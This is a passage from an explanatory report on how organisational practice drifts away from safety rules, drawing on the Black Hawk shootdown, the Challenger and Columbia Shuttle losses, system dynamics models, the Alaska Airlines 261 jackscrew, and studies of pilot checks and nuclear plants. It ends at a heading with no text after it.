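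The people who design a large operation have to imagine the day when all its parts must work together, and they write rules for that day. On most days the parts hardly interact, so much of what the rules demand seems pointless, and each group tends to gradually replace them with whatever suits its own tasks. The new habits work, and newcomers learn them as the normal way to do things. When something then brings the groups into close contact, each has stopped following the written rules but expects the others to be following them, so their actions no longer fit together.

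Rasmussen's cost and effort gradients explain why practice moves away from the rules, and Snook explains why the change caused harm when it did. The handoff habit was harmless on every trip to Zakhu but became dangerous when a helicopter flew deep into the zone while the fighters were searching it. Unlike normalization of deviance, in which people examine a warning sign and come to accept it, practical drift can happen without anyone noticing anything wrong.

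A long run without accidents helps practice drift away from the rules. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, argue that when incidents become rare, people lose the awareness that kept them careful, and managers move money from safety to performance. They cite the shootdown as a case in which separate local decisions created the conditions for an accident.

But there were warning signs during the 1,000 days. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking their radars onto them too often and asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. They got new radios only after the accident. GAO learned that near-collisions in the air and unsafe refuelling had led to a safety meeting in late February or early March 1994. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots at first ignored an Airborne Command Element's order to break off from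 an Iraqi aircraft. The radar complaint in particular was evidence that fighters and helicopters were already meeting. Practical drift explains why a group sees nothing wrong with its own habits, but not why commanders did so little when people told them of problems.

### Comparing the two accounts

Both accounts rely on evidence that may be unreliable. The military investigated 14 officers for possible offences and court-martialled one, the AWACS supervisor, who was acquitted. The pilots' stories changed between April and the later hearings. A controller facing prosecution has a motive to say that everyone worked as he did, so testimony about customary practice is less trustworthy than the documents, such as the two versions of the daily order.

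Where the two accounts of the AWACS crew conflict, Leveson's is more convincing than Snook's. Snook emphasises that a broken radar console forced the en-route controller to sit away from the zone controller, and that the crew had never trained as a team. Leveson replies that controllers did not hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side, and that the en-route controller could not have told his colleague where the helicopters were because he did not know. Snook also cites an aircrew norm of saying as little as possible on the radio, which might explain why nobody corrected the transponder code. Leveson points out that the controllers had known about the wrong code for months and could have raised it on the ground.

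Her method is also better at finding things that were missing altogether. The analyst starts from a constraint and asks who enforces it, which leads to the vacant liaison post and the outdated plan, neither of which came about through daily habit. However, she overstates how narrow the official view was. She criticises a summary by the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, that reduced the accident to four errors, but the investigation board's president had traced the chain of events back to the task force's failure to give its component organisations clear guidance.

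Snook better explains why the habits lasted. Saying that nobody enforced a constraint does not explain why competent people were content to leave it unenforced, or why an instructor would teach a new crew to ignore helicopters. Leveson mentions efficiency and local adaptation, but only as one entry in a long list of flaws. The length of that list is a reason for caution, because Leveson, Allen and Storey first applied STAMP to the shootdown to evaluate the model, and a search of every level of an organisation after a disaster is bound to find something at each.

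Neither account adequately covers the two pilots' haste. The helicopters were slow, posed no threat, and were flying away from the area where the refugees lived. The officer directing the mission from the ground told GAO that the fighters could have gone back to Turkey to refuel and still caught them. The operation's commander blamed the haste on rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who had made all the recent kills and would arrive 10 to 15 minutes later. If the two pilots had made a second pass or consulted the Airborne Command Element, the flight might have ended safely, with all five gaps still in place. But GAO found it hard to say whether consulting that officer would have changed the outcome, and he too thought the Black Hawks had landed.

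### What a reviewer could have checked

Without knowing that an accident was coming, a reviewer could have followed Leveson and started with a constraint, such as the one that fighter pilots must know about every friendly aircraft in the zone, then tested the channel that was supposed to satisfy it. The simplest test would have been to trace the details of one helicopter flight from the Army's desk to an F-15 pilot's clipboard, which they would not have reached. The reviewer could also have compared the two copies of the daily order and asked who was now doing the departed liaison officer's job.

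Snook's theory implies that a review should examine how people actually work. A reviewer would have sat with an AWACS crew for a few missions and watched what they did when a helicopter called. The reviewer would then have asked the helicopter crews and fighter pilots what they thought the controllers did, since the danger lies in the difference between the answers. An exercise could have tested all three groups together, for example by sending a helicopter towards Irbil during the morning search, with the fighters unarmed. This would have exposed the neglected Delta Points, which a review of documents would probably have missed because on paper the system was still in use.

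Within a day of the shootdown, commanders required the daily order to include helicopter flight times. Controllers later had to broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters to all aircraft in the zone. A team that assessed the whole operation in June 1994 made more than 40 recommendations, and GAO reports that a second team made 166 more in October 1995. Both reports are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the problems the second team found were new and how many the first team had missed.

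## The Space Shuttle: how warnings and waivers became routine

Most of the people involved in the Black Hawk shootdown did not know how far practice had moved from the rules. At NASA, by contrast, engineers studied the flaws that would later destroy two Space Shuttles, and managers considered them at formal reviews before approving more flights. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people aboard.

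A Shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter for the crew, a large external fuel tank and two solid-fuel rocket boosters. Each booster was built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments against hot gas. Foam insulated the tank. On Challenger a booster joint failed, and on Columbia a piece of foam came off the tank and hit the left wing.

### The O-ring record

The joint's designers did not expect hot gas to erode the O-rings. When it did, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and worked on small fixes while the Shuttle kept flying. In its August 2003 report, which compares the two accidents, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board treats that first acceptance as the turning point. From then on, engineers took erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. They added the damage from each flight that survived to the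 "experience base", their record of what the joint had tolerated, and this made slightly worse damage easier to accept the next time.

A much stronger warning came in January 1985, after a Shuttle stood on the launch pad through three unusually cold nights. Engineers found that gas had eroded a primary O-ring and reached the secondary ring behind it. They realised they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but collecting it stayed a low priority. They had seen erosion of the primary ring before, the secondary was undamaged, and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. In the month before Challenger's last launch, NASA closed the joint's entry in its problem-reporting system.

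The cold returned the following January. The evening before the launch, 34 people in three places discussed it by telephone. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). One of them, Roger Boisjoly, could not quantify the danger and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness" in the data they had. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but now they had to show that it was unsafe, and nobody had done the tests that might have shown this. Thiokol's managers conferred privately and overruled the engineers. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

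### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the case because she was looking for an organisation that had broken its own rules. She told Columbia Magazine that the official report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". When she read the underlying documents in the National Archives, she found that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it.

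Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes the normalization of deviance, in which a group encounters something that its design or rules do not allow for, examines it, finds a reason to accept it, and afterwards treats it as normal. This can happen without anyone concealing anything or knowingly gambling. NASA's review procedure contributed to the process because each signed approval became a precedent for the next.

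The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on Challenger, had compared these launches to Russian roulette. The Board considers this unfair, since someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may be fatal, while NASA's staff judged each launch on its own and thought it safe. But Feynman also made a statistical point that does not depend on what anyone believed. He thought the chance of losing a Shuttle was around one in a hundred per flight. At that rate, the probability that the first 24 flights would all succeed is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. With a perfectly safe Shuttle it would be 100%, which is only about 1.3 times as high. The 24 successes were therefore much weaker evidence of safety than NASA took them to be.

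### The same pattern with foam

NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, but debris hit the orbiter on all 113 Shuttle missions up to Columbia's last. It mostly damaged the fragile tiles of the heat shield, which technicians replaced between flights, and managers came to see foam as a maintenance problem. They classed new strikes as "in-family", meaning within past experience. That label reduced the attention given to familiar problems, although NASA had introduced it after Challenger to draw more attention to unfamiliar ones.

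The largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the struts that held the orbiter's nose to the tank. The Board counted seven losses of foam from the ramp, about one for every ten flights with usable pictures. Two of these had gone unnoticed until the Board made NASA look at the photographs again.

In October 2002, a piece of bipod foam damaged part of a booster. Managers had classed every earlier bipod loss they knew of as an in-flight anomaly, but they gave this one the lower status of an "action" for the tank's engineers. The deadline for finding the cause fell after the next launch, and managers then postponed it until after Columbia's. At the review before the next launch, staff justified flying by repeating old assessments of foam, and at Columbia's review nobody discussed the October strike.

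Foam hit Columbia 81.9 seconds after liftoff. Engineers at several NASA centres began analysing the strike without waiting for orders, and some asked for the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled the request and told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures, without explaining how. To estimate the damage, the engineers relied on a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, repeatedly called foam a maintenance issue. Yet when she looked up the justification for flying after the October strike, she called it "lousy" in an email. As in 1986, engineers had to prove that there was a danger, and this time they lacked the pictures that might have shown it.

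The two histories differ in ways that matter for Vaughan's theory. Before Challenger, booster engineers wrote a series of increasingly worried memos, but the Board found no similar series about foam. NASA had also expected some tile damage from the start and budgeted for repairs, so its staff had less to get used to. Vaughan took part in the Board's investigation, so its agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

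NASA stopped flying, sometimes for months, when engineers found faulty wiring or cracks in parts whose failure would clearly destroy a Shuttle. Yet the same managers let a foam investigation slip past two launches, which supports the view that classification was decisive. Managers were also short of time. NASA had promised to deliver a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Delays had built up by the late summer of 2002, and meeting the date would take ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. The workforce reported undue pressure. Senior managers denied it, but the Board believed the workforce.

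### Waivers and hazard analyses that stood still

NASA kept a list of critical items, parts whose failure could be dangerous. When it could not redesign or replace such a part, it granted a waiver, formal permission to fly with it anyway. The Board found 5,396 hazards on the list, of which 4,222 were in the categories for failures that could destroy the orbiter and kill its crew. Of those, 3,233 had waivers. More than 36% of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

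Even a well-run space program needs waivers, because every spacecraft has some parts that cannot have a backup, and someone has to decide whether to fly with them. But flights keep producing evidence about how those parts behave, so someone needs to keep checking whether each waiver is still justified, just as the TCAS designers' assumption about air traffic needs checking.

The hazard analyses had a similar weakness. The Shuttle's designers had identified foam damage to the heat shield as a hazard decades before the Columbia accident. But Leveson points out that NASA's standard called for analysts to revisit a hazard only when a design was new or had changed. In the years before the accident, NASA had dropped its process for updating the analyses after anomalies in flight, and it had no procedure for deciding whether an anomaly was related to a known hazard. As a result, even repeated foam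 loss in flight did not trigger a new analysis.

Responsibility for foam strikes was also split between two offices, because the foam came off the tank and hit the orbiter. Sometimes the orbiter's office had to respond and sometimes the tank's did. Leplat expected accidents to cluster at boundaries like this. A hazard analysis of the whole Shuttle might have covered the problem, but from 2001 the programme no longer required its contractor Boeing to do one, and Boeing analysed only the separate subsystems.

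The records made the trend harder to see. Staff entered a foam strike in the main problem database only if managers had declared it an in-flight anomaly. When managers downgraded a strike, they also removed it from the evidence the next reviewer would find. The Board concluded that NASA had more than enough data to detect trends but had scattered it across databases that few people could use.

NASA had a safety organisation that might have objected, but it depended on the Shuttle programme for most of its money. Officials told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but investigators found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. The aviation journalist Warwick quotes a Board member, Stephen Turcotte, on the remedy: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

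### How success reduces safety effort

NASA had rebuilt its safety organisation after Challenger and put a senior official in charge. Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, argue that these protections slowly decayed because the pressures on the agency had not changed. They explain the decay with a feedback loop in which a run without accidents produces the complacency that Marais and Leveson describe, leading managers to cut safety work, which raises risk. Because an accident usually takes years to happen, the cut appears harmless, which makes the next one easier to justify.

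The presidential commission on Challenger had already described part of this loop. Marais and Leveson recount that NASA declared the Shuttle operational after its test flights and then cut back several safety and quality organisations, apparently because it thought routine flights would need less of their work.

An invented example shows how much added risk the delay can hide. Suppose a fleet flies six times a year and starts with a 1-in-400 chance of losing a vehicle on each flight. Managers trim the safety programme after every year without a loss, and the risk per flight doubles every five years.

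| Years | Chance of a loss per flight | Chance of five years without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1 in 400 | 93% |
| 6–10 | 1 in 200 | 86% |
| 11–15 | 1 in 100 | 74% |
| 16–20 | 1 in 50 | 55% |

The chance of getting through the first 15 years without a loss is about 59%, so the managers will probably enter year 16 with no losses and eight times the original risk.

System dynamics is a method for analysing how such loops behave over time. Jay Forrester developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1950s. A model consists of stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, and flows that fill or drain them. In a reinforcing loop, a change feeds back to produce more change in the same direction. In a balancing loop, a change triggers a response that opposes it, as in a thermostat. A delay in a balancing loop can cause overshoot, as when a helmsman turns the rudder further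 because the ship has not yet responded, and sends it towards the opposite bank.

Leveson and colleagues introduce the mathematics with a piece of news spreading through 100 people, of whom one knows it at the start. If K people know it, the number who learn it each month is

K × (100 − K) / 100

The news reaches about one new person a month at first, and 25 a month once half the group knows. Only about seven people have heard it after two months, but more than 90 have after seven. A reinforcing loop can run for some time before anyone notices it, and by then it may be moving fast.

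Building a full model takes skill and time, so Marais and Leveson, later joined by Joseph Saleh, proposed a set of safety archetypes as a starting point for analysts. These are small diagrams of loops that recur in many organisations. One is the complacency loop, and another describes how managers under pressure lower a safety programme's goals or keep postponing its deadlines when it is slow to show results. The foam investigation, whose deadline slipped past two launches, fits this second archetype well. For both patterns, they proposed tying safety effort to something other than the recent accident record, such as continuous measurement of risk or a standard that an outside body enforces.

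The MIT group's simple model of Columbia combines complacency with launch pressure. Meeting a launch target raises expectations, which leads to more pressure and more launches, while budget cuts and confidence both reduce safety work. In simulations, risk rose gradually until an accident restored the safety effort, and then the cycle began again. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, conclude that managers should examine safety most carefully when a programme seems most successful. In a larger version of the model, hiring contractors made little difference to risk until NASA could no longer oversee them, after which risk rose steeply.

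These models show that the loop can produce such a history, but not that it produced NASA's. The models include complacency as an input, so it is unsurprising that it appears in their output, and two accidents are too few to establish a cycle. Warwick reports the Board's finding that the Shuttle's budget and workforce shrank by 40% in the 1990s, and the Board traced much of the pressure for these cuts to the White House and Congress. Safety might therefore have lost funding in those years even without complacency at NASA. Still, a run of successful flights probably made cutting safety staff seem less painful than many other cuts.

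### Analysing the new Technical Authority

The Board recommended taking control of technical requirements away from the people responsible for the schedule. An independent authority would control the requirements, have sole power to grant waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly, and analyse hazards across the whole Shuttle. Headquarters would fund it directly. NASA modelled its version, the Independent Technical Authority, partly on SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. In May 2004, nine months after the Board reported, officials were still working out the details, according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004).

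In the design that followed, NASA's chief engineer held the authority and delegated parts of it to senior specialists called technical warrant holders. The warrant holders relied on engineers inside the projects, called "trusted agents". NASA asked the MIT group to help plan a review of the new structure, and the group analysed it much as an engineer would the interlock on a power source.

The hazard was poor engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident. The analysts derived requirements from it, for example that qualified experts must make safety-related technical decisions and that employees must have a way to raise technical concerns. They then did a gap analysis, in which they matched each requirement to the people responsible for meeting it and looked for requirements assigned to nobody.

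The gap analysis found that every channel for raising a concern ran through the warrant holders. An engineer who thought a warrant holder was doing the job badly, or that the authority was not working, had no defined way to say so. The authority therefore received feedback about the Shuttle but little about its own performance. A separate channel was feasible, because NASA already had an independent engineering and safety centre that took requests from outside the chain of command. Government Executive reports that at least two of the centre's first 49 requests came from anonymous informants.

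Leveson reports two further gaps that bear directly on Columbia. Nobody clearly had the job of keeping hazard analyses up to date and checking every anomaly for potential hazards, and the plans didn't specify who would train engineers and managers to use the results. Before the reorganisation, safety offices at NASA's centres had done many of these tasks. The plan moved much of the work to the engineers without specifying exactly who would do what, so each side could assume the other was doing it.

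Next the analysts asked how the authority's own decisions could become unsafe, using STPA's four kinds of inadequate control.

| Kind of risk | How it could arise |
|---|---|
| The authority approves something unsafe | A warrant holder grants a bad waiver because of poor information or pressure from the programme |
| It refuses something safe | Excessive caution obstructs NASA's missions and costs the authority support |
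| It decides too slowly | Engineers stop waiting for approval and work around the warrant holder |
| Its good decisions have no effect | Designers, builders and operators carry on as before |

By applying these to each person's duties, the MIT group identified about 250 risks. NASA's experts, working separately through interviews and meetings, had listed about 100, all of which were on the MIT list. The difference overstates the structured method's advantage, because the MIT group also analysed Congress and the White House, while NASA had a narrower purpose, and Leveson acknowledges that NASA's experts may have considered some of the extra risks and discarded them. Because 250 risks were too many to act on, the MIT group sorted them into those that needed checking at once, those that could wait, and those that routine inspections could handle. It put staff support for the authority in the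 first category.

### What the simulations found

The group built a system dynamics model to see how the authority might fare over time. It combined nine smaller models, which covered such things as launch rate, safety staffing, the ageing of the Shuttles, and the authority itself. The modellers tested each part separately, for instance by checking that safety resources stayed constant when they removed all budget and schedule pressure. They then ran the whole model 200 times, randomly varying the settings that described the authority by up to 30% in either direction.

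The authority succeeded in more than three-quarters of the runs. Its effectiveness rose quickly, and risk stayed low for a long time. Even in these runs, success led to complacency, safety analyses became less thorough, and the authority slowly weakened. In the sample run that Dulac and colleagues describe, a serious incident or accident occurred at about month 850.

In the other runs, the authority's standing rose briefly and then collapsed. With too few staff or too little support, it lost credibility and could no longer attract good people, which reduced its credibility further. Accidents followed, and NASA put more money into safety, but by then the warrant holders had too little standing to use the money well. They were overwhelmed with problems and issued many waivers to keep the Shuttle flying.

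The buildup of waivers in these runs became noticeable only once risk was already rising fast, so counting them would have given a late warning. Some other signs appeared earlier in the model. The Board's figure of 3,233 is good evidence that controls had decayed by 2003, but a manager who had waited for the count to look alarming would probably have waited too long.

The modelling also pointed to a weakness in the authority's independence. Warrant holders had their own budgets and chain of command, but trusted agents also worked for the projects, and people outside the authority did much of the safety analysis. A warrant holder free from schedule pressure could still be relying on information from people under that pressure.

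The three-quarters figure depends on the starting values and the 30% range that the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of NASA's chance of success. In an earlier run, an independent authority greatly reduced risk, but the researchers had represented the authority by assuming better reporting, better reviews and more power for safety staff, so the benefit largely followed from those assumptions. The model is more useful for showing which conditions separate the two outcomes, and that the collapse reinforces itself once it is under way.

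### What became of the authority

The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, still headed the authority when NASA held its 2005 risk management conference. SpaceNews reported that Sharon Thomas, who worked on the space station programme, told managers there that the agency's reorganisation had "no buy-in at the grassroots level". The MIT group had named lack of support as an immediate danger, but Thomas was one employee speaking about NASA's changes in general.

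NASA later gave up the system of warrant holders and delegated technical authority through the directors of its field centres. The structure the MIT group had simulated therefore did not last long enough to test the model's forecasts, which covered 1,000 months, or about 83 years. Dulac and colleagues had said that their warning signs still needed to be evaluated on the real system.

The Shuttle flew 22 more missions after Columbia and retired in July 2011 without another fatal accident. That record is weak evidence that the reforms worked. Even if the risk had stayed at its pre-reform rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three.

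## Is drift a real process or a pattern seen in hindsight?

People know about the Herald, the Black Hawks and the two lost Shuttles because each ended in deaths. Investigators worked backwards from each loss and found years of small departures from the rules. Ferry companies that loosened their procedures and never lost a ship were not investigated in this way. A sceptic can therefore argue that organisations adapt all the time, that most adaptations end well, and that "drift" is only a name for the ones that happened to come before a disaster.

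In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 800 have loosened a safety procedure in the past ten years, and ten have had a serious accident. If loosening a procedure has no effect on safety, investigators will still find a loosened procedure in about eight of the ten accidents. If it triples the risk, they will find one in about nine. Ten reports are too few to distinguish between these two cases. Doing so would require data on many more accidents, and a count of loosened procedures at companies that had no accidents.

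Airline audits provide a rough count of how often crews depart from procedure. *Bad Habits* (Werfelman, 2016) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cited audits of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013. Crews intentionally departed from procedure at least once on 49% of those flights. Someone investigating an airliner crash would therefore have about an even chance of finding a deliberate departure, even if the departure had nothing to do with the crash.

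### What would count against the theory

Drift theory combines three claims that could be wrong separately: practice moves in one direction over the years instead of wandering, pressure to save money and effort causes this movement, and the movement makes accidents more likely. If compliance with a safety check stayed level for years while the pressure to skip it continued, that would count against the claim about direction. If companies under strong financial pressure were as safe as others, that would count against the claim about cause. If researchers tracked new shortcuts from the start and found that nearly all were harmless, there would be little reason to treat adaptation as a danger.

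Supporters of drift could still explain a record that shows no change, however. Cook and Rasmussen (2005) argue in *Going Solid* that organisations often work close to a safety margin they have set for themselves, and that those further away tend to move towards it. If practice drifts more slowly once it reaches the margin, an unchanging record could mean that practice never moved or that it moved before the record began. Only records that begin when a procedure is new could show which happened.

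### The grease on Alaska Airlines 261

Sidney Dekker, a human-factors researcher, calls the process "drift into failure" and accepts much of the hindsight objection. In *Why we need new accident models*, he argues that earlier decisions look like failures only after the accident, and he criticises investigators who list them without explaining why nobody saw them as failures at the time. But he maintains that the drift itself is real, and his main example includes dates and figures.

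In 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-80 crashed into the Pacific off California after the mechanism that adjusts its horizontal tail gave way. A motor turns a jackscrew, which drives a nut up or down, and the nut moves the tail. Without enough grease, the screw grinds away the nut's thread. Over the years the time between greasings grew:

| Year | Flight hours between greasings | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
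| Mid-1960s | 300–350 | The manufacturer's original recommendation |
| 1985 | 700 | Mechanics greased the part at every second "B check" |
| 1987 | 1,000 | B checks moved further apart |
| 1991 | 1,200 | The job had moved to "A checks", which now moved further apart |
| 1994 | 1,600 | A checks moved further apart again |
| 1996 | About 2,550 | The rule became every eight months, with no limit on hours |

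The airline also lengthened the interval between thread-wear tests, from 2,500 flight hours before 1985 to about 9,550 in 1996. The regulator agreed to these changes. When mechanics tested the accident aircraft in 1997, the play between nut and screw was exactly the permitted maximum of 0.040 inches. A later test gave a lower figure, and they released the aircraft without replacing anything. Nobody tested the wear again before the crash.

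Dekker attributes the drift to an imbalance in feedback. Managers can immediately measure the time and money a longer interval saves, but nobody can easily measure how much it reduces safety, and each uneventful flight seems to confirm that the change was harmless. People then treat the new interval as the starting point for the next extension, and their idea of what deserves reporting changes too. Before 1985, missing the 2,500-hour test might have counted as an incident, but by 1996 a far longer gap was the official schedule. The mechanic who last greased the part worked at night with a head lamp and reached it through small access panels, which he considered ordinary work. Dekker concludes that in very safe industries incident reports are a poor guide to the next accident.

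The maintenance intervals are better evidence than the testimony after the Black Hawk shootdown, because the airline set them years before anyone had a reason to shift blame. They still have the selection problem, because when the airline spaced out its A, B and C checks, it also delayed other jobs done at those checks, and Dekker does not say how the other parts fared. All five changes in the table lengthened the interval. If increases and reductions were equally likely, the chance of this would be 1 in 32, which is unusual for one part but unsurprising somewhere among a few dozen.

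Dekker warns that a safe flight does not prove that the decision behind it was safe, and by the same reasoning, a crash does not prove that the decision was unsafe. The jackscrew case is stronger than most because grease prevents the kind of wear that destroyed the thread. But investigators found no sign that the part was adequately greased at the last scheduled job, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without adequate grease. A missed or poorly done job may have mattered as much as the long interval.

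### When the rule moves too

An auditor who checked only whether Alaska's mechanics followed the schedule would have missed the drift, because the schedule had changed too. In *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, Krasnovsky (2026) tries to measure changes in practice and changes in the standard separately. He points out that Rasmussen's diagram does not specify what to measure, in what units, or where the boundaries lie.

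His example is a program that calls another program and tries again if the call fails. Retries rescue some failed calls but add work, so engineers limit them. Let *r* be the share of all attempts that are retries and *ρ* the highest share allowed. The margin is *m* = *ρ* − *r*, and any change in it has two parts:

Δ*m* = Δ*ρ* − Δ*r*

In each of two of his test runs, 20 of 120 attempts were retries, or 16.7%, against a limit of 50%. The margin was the same in both, but the share of retries had just risen in one run and fallen in the other. When he lowered the limit to 20% for one of them, the margin shrank from 33.3 percentage points to 3.3, although the program's behaviour had not changed. At Alaska, the permitted interval and the actual one grew together, so the margin on paper stayed the same even though the metal was no stronger than before.

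Krasnovsky's method makes the direction of drift measurable, which partly answers the complaint that drift is whatever an investigator decides to call it. His tests used faults he had scripted and limits he had chosen, and he says nobody has yet linked those limits to actual service failures. The method also leaves out the organisational pressures that Rasmussen thought caused drift.

Leveson's hazard analyses also avoid relying on hindsight, because analysts write down their assumptions before anything goes wrong. Anyone could compare the traffic density that the designers of TCAS assumed with actual traffic in any later year. A figure above the assumed maximum would show a change even if no accident had happened, though it wouldn't prove that the risk had risen.

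### Counting pre-takeoff checks

On 31 May 2014 a Gulfstream business jet overran the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people aboard. The pilots had left on the gust lock, a device that holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked. They would have discovered this if they had moved the controls through their full range before takeoff, as the manufacturer required. Recorded data showed that they had skipped the full check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. The NTSB thought that "procedural drift" had probably affected them. But skipping the check that often is a settled habit, and the recordings did not show how it began. The investigators inferred that the crew had decided earlier to drop the check.

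The NTSB found no figures on how often crews skipped all or part of the flight-control check before takeoff, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) for some. A project team analysed recordings of 143,756 flights made from 2013 to 2015 by 379 aircraft of more than 30 types. It counted a check as complete only if every required control surface had moved fully in both directions. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) reports that crews did only part of the check on 15.62% of flights and none of it on 2.03%, a total of 17.66% after rounding. Nearly all of these flights must have ended safely, so no accident inquiry would have counted them.

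The overall rate varied from month to month between 13.35% and 21.99% but did not climb. It averaged 17.66% up to the NTSB's final report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months after it. In the first month, January 2013, the total was about average because partial checks were at their rarest while skipping the check altogether was at its most common. Partial checks were most common in August 2015, so they might look like drift if considered alone.

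These figures are evidence against steady drift over the three years, at least for this check. Drift could still have happened and ended before 2013. Some crews may also have got worse while others improved, which the figures would not show because the team pooled the data and removed anything that identified an operator. The sample came from the roughly 1% of business operators that had a programme for monitoring flight data, and they may well be more careful than the rest.

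One change does resemble what Rasmussen expected of safety campaigns. The share of flights with no check at all averaged 2.80% before the Bedford accident and 1.47% after it, with a low of 0.91% in October 2014. By the end of 2015 it had risen to 2.03%. This looks like the effect of a scare wearing off, but the numbers are small. If flights were spread evenly over the three years, the rise from the low point is about 45 more unchecked flights a month, and four or five aircraft whose crews had stopped checking could account for it.

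### Nuclear plants under market pressure

If cost pressure causes drift, a sudden increase in competition should make dangerous plants less safe. Reactor sales in the United States came close to testing this. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, but the new owners had to compete at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

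Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at reactors they kept, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If malfunctions fell by five a year at the sold plants and by three at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be a reduction of two a year. Subtracting one change from the other removes trends that affected the whole industry.

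In a summary on a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reports that safety improved after the sales. She found falls in fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation, and "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction), although the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Meanwhile, according to earlier research that she cites, the sold plants increased their output by 10 percentage points. She suggests that the new owners took better care of their plants because every day of shutdown cost them a lot of profit, whereas the old pricing system had weakened the incentive to avoid shutdowns.

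The improvement may be smaller than Hausman thought. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered problems in the methods and data. The effect shrank, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The two sides disagree about whether competition improved safety, but neither found that it made the plants less safe, as a simple version of Rasmussen's theory would have predicted it would.

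A more careful version of the drift hypothesis might still hold. Drift should be most likely where a safeguard costs money and its absence does not interrupt the work. A neglected backup pump causes no trouble until someone needs it. On the Herald, leaving early saved time and open doors usually had no consequences. By contrast, an unplanned shutdown interrupts electricity sales, so the owner has an immediate reason to prevent it. Initiating events are a poor test of this version because they reflect how smoothly a plant runs as well as how safe it is.

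Hausman cautions that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. Her explanation also depends on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, and she thinks the result might not hold for a plant about to close, because its owner has less future profit to protect.

### Simulating Rasmussen's diagram

Morrison and Wears turned Rasmussen's drawing into a system dynamics model, the type of simulation the MIT group used for NASA. *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) extended the model to shipping companies, where managers ashore direct crews at sea.

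The main variable is the operating point, a number that is higher when the company is working more safely. An accident happens if practice falls below the safety boundary, but nobody knows exactly where that boundary is. The company therefore sets a marginal boundary somewhat above its best guess. Efficiency pressure pushes the operating point down and safety pressure pushes it up. Crews' shortcuts, called "excursions" in the model, temporarily lower practice further.

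The loop that produces drift starts with a near miss. When a shortcut crosses the marginal boundary, safety pressure rises and managers pull the operating point back up. But because there was no accident, they also decide the lower position was acceptable and lower the marginal boundary. The new boundary generates less safety pressure, so the operating point sinks and the next shortcut can go further. In a similar loop, managers come to expect cheaper work when they see it cause no accident. Nizar and colleagues added a workload loop, in which efficiency pressure gives crews more to do and they take more shortcuts in response.

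The researchers compared managers who notice only part of what crews are doing with managers who notice all of it, and ran each case 100 times for each simulation length.

| Length of run | Average accidents, managers see part | Average accidents, managers see all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 4 years | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| 10 years | 8.56 | 4.99 |
| 15 years | 13.10 | 7.79 |

Better information reduced accidents by about 41% in the longer runs, but well-informed managers still had accidents because the pressures remained. In the table, one-year runs with poorly informed managers averaged 0.40 accidents, while the differences between the longer runs give a steady rate of about 0.91 a year. So in this model, risk rises early and then levels off. The same would have to be true of pre-takeoff checks if their flat record were the end of an earlier drift.

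The model uses no data from shipping companies, and its quantities have no real units. It can show that Rasmussen's mechanism is coherent, because its loops produce drift without anyone choosing it, but it can't show how many organisations behave this way. The result depends on managers lowering their standards after a harmless near miss. If they raised them instead, the same loop would keep the company away from the boundary. Researchers could find out which response is more common by tracking what companies do after near misses, without waiting for an accident.

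### Hollnagel's case for adaptation

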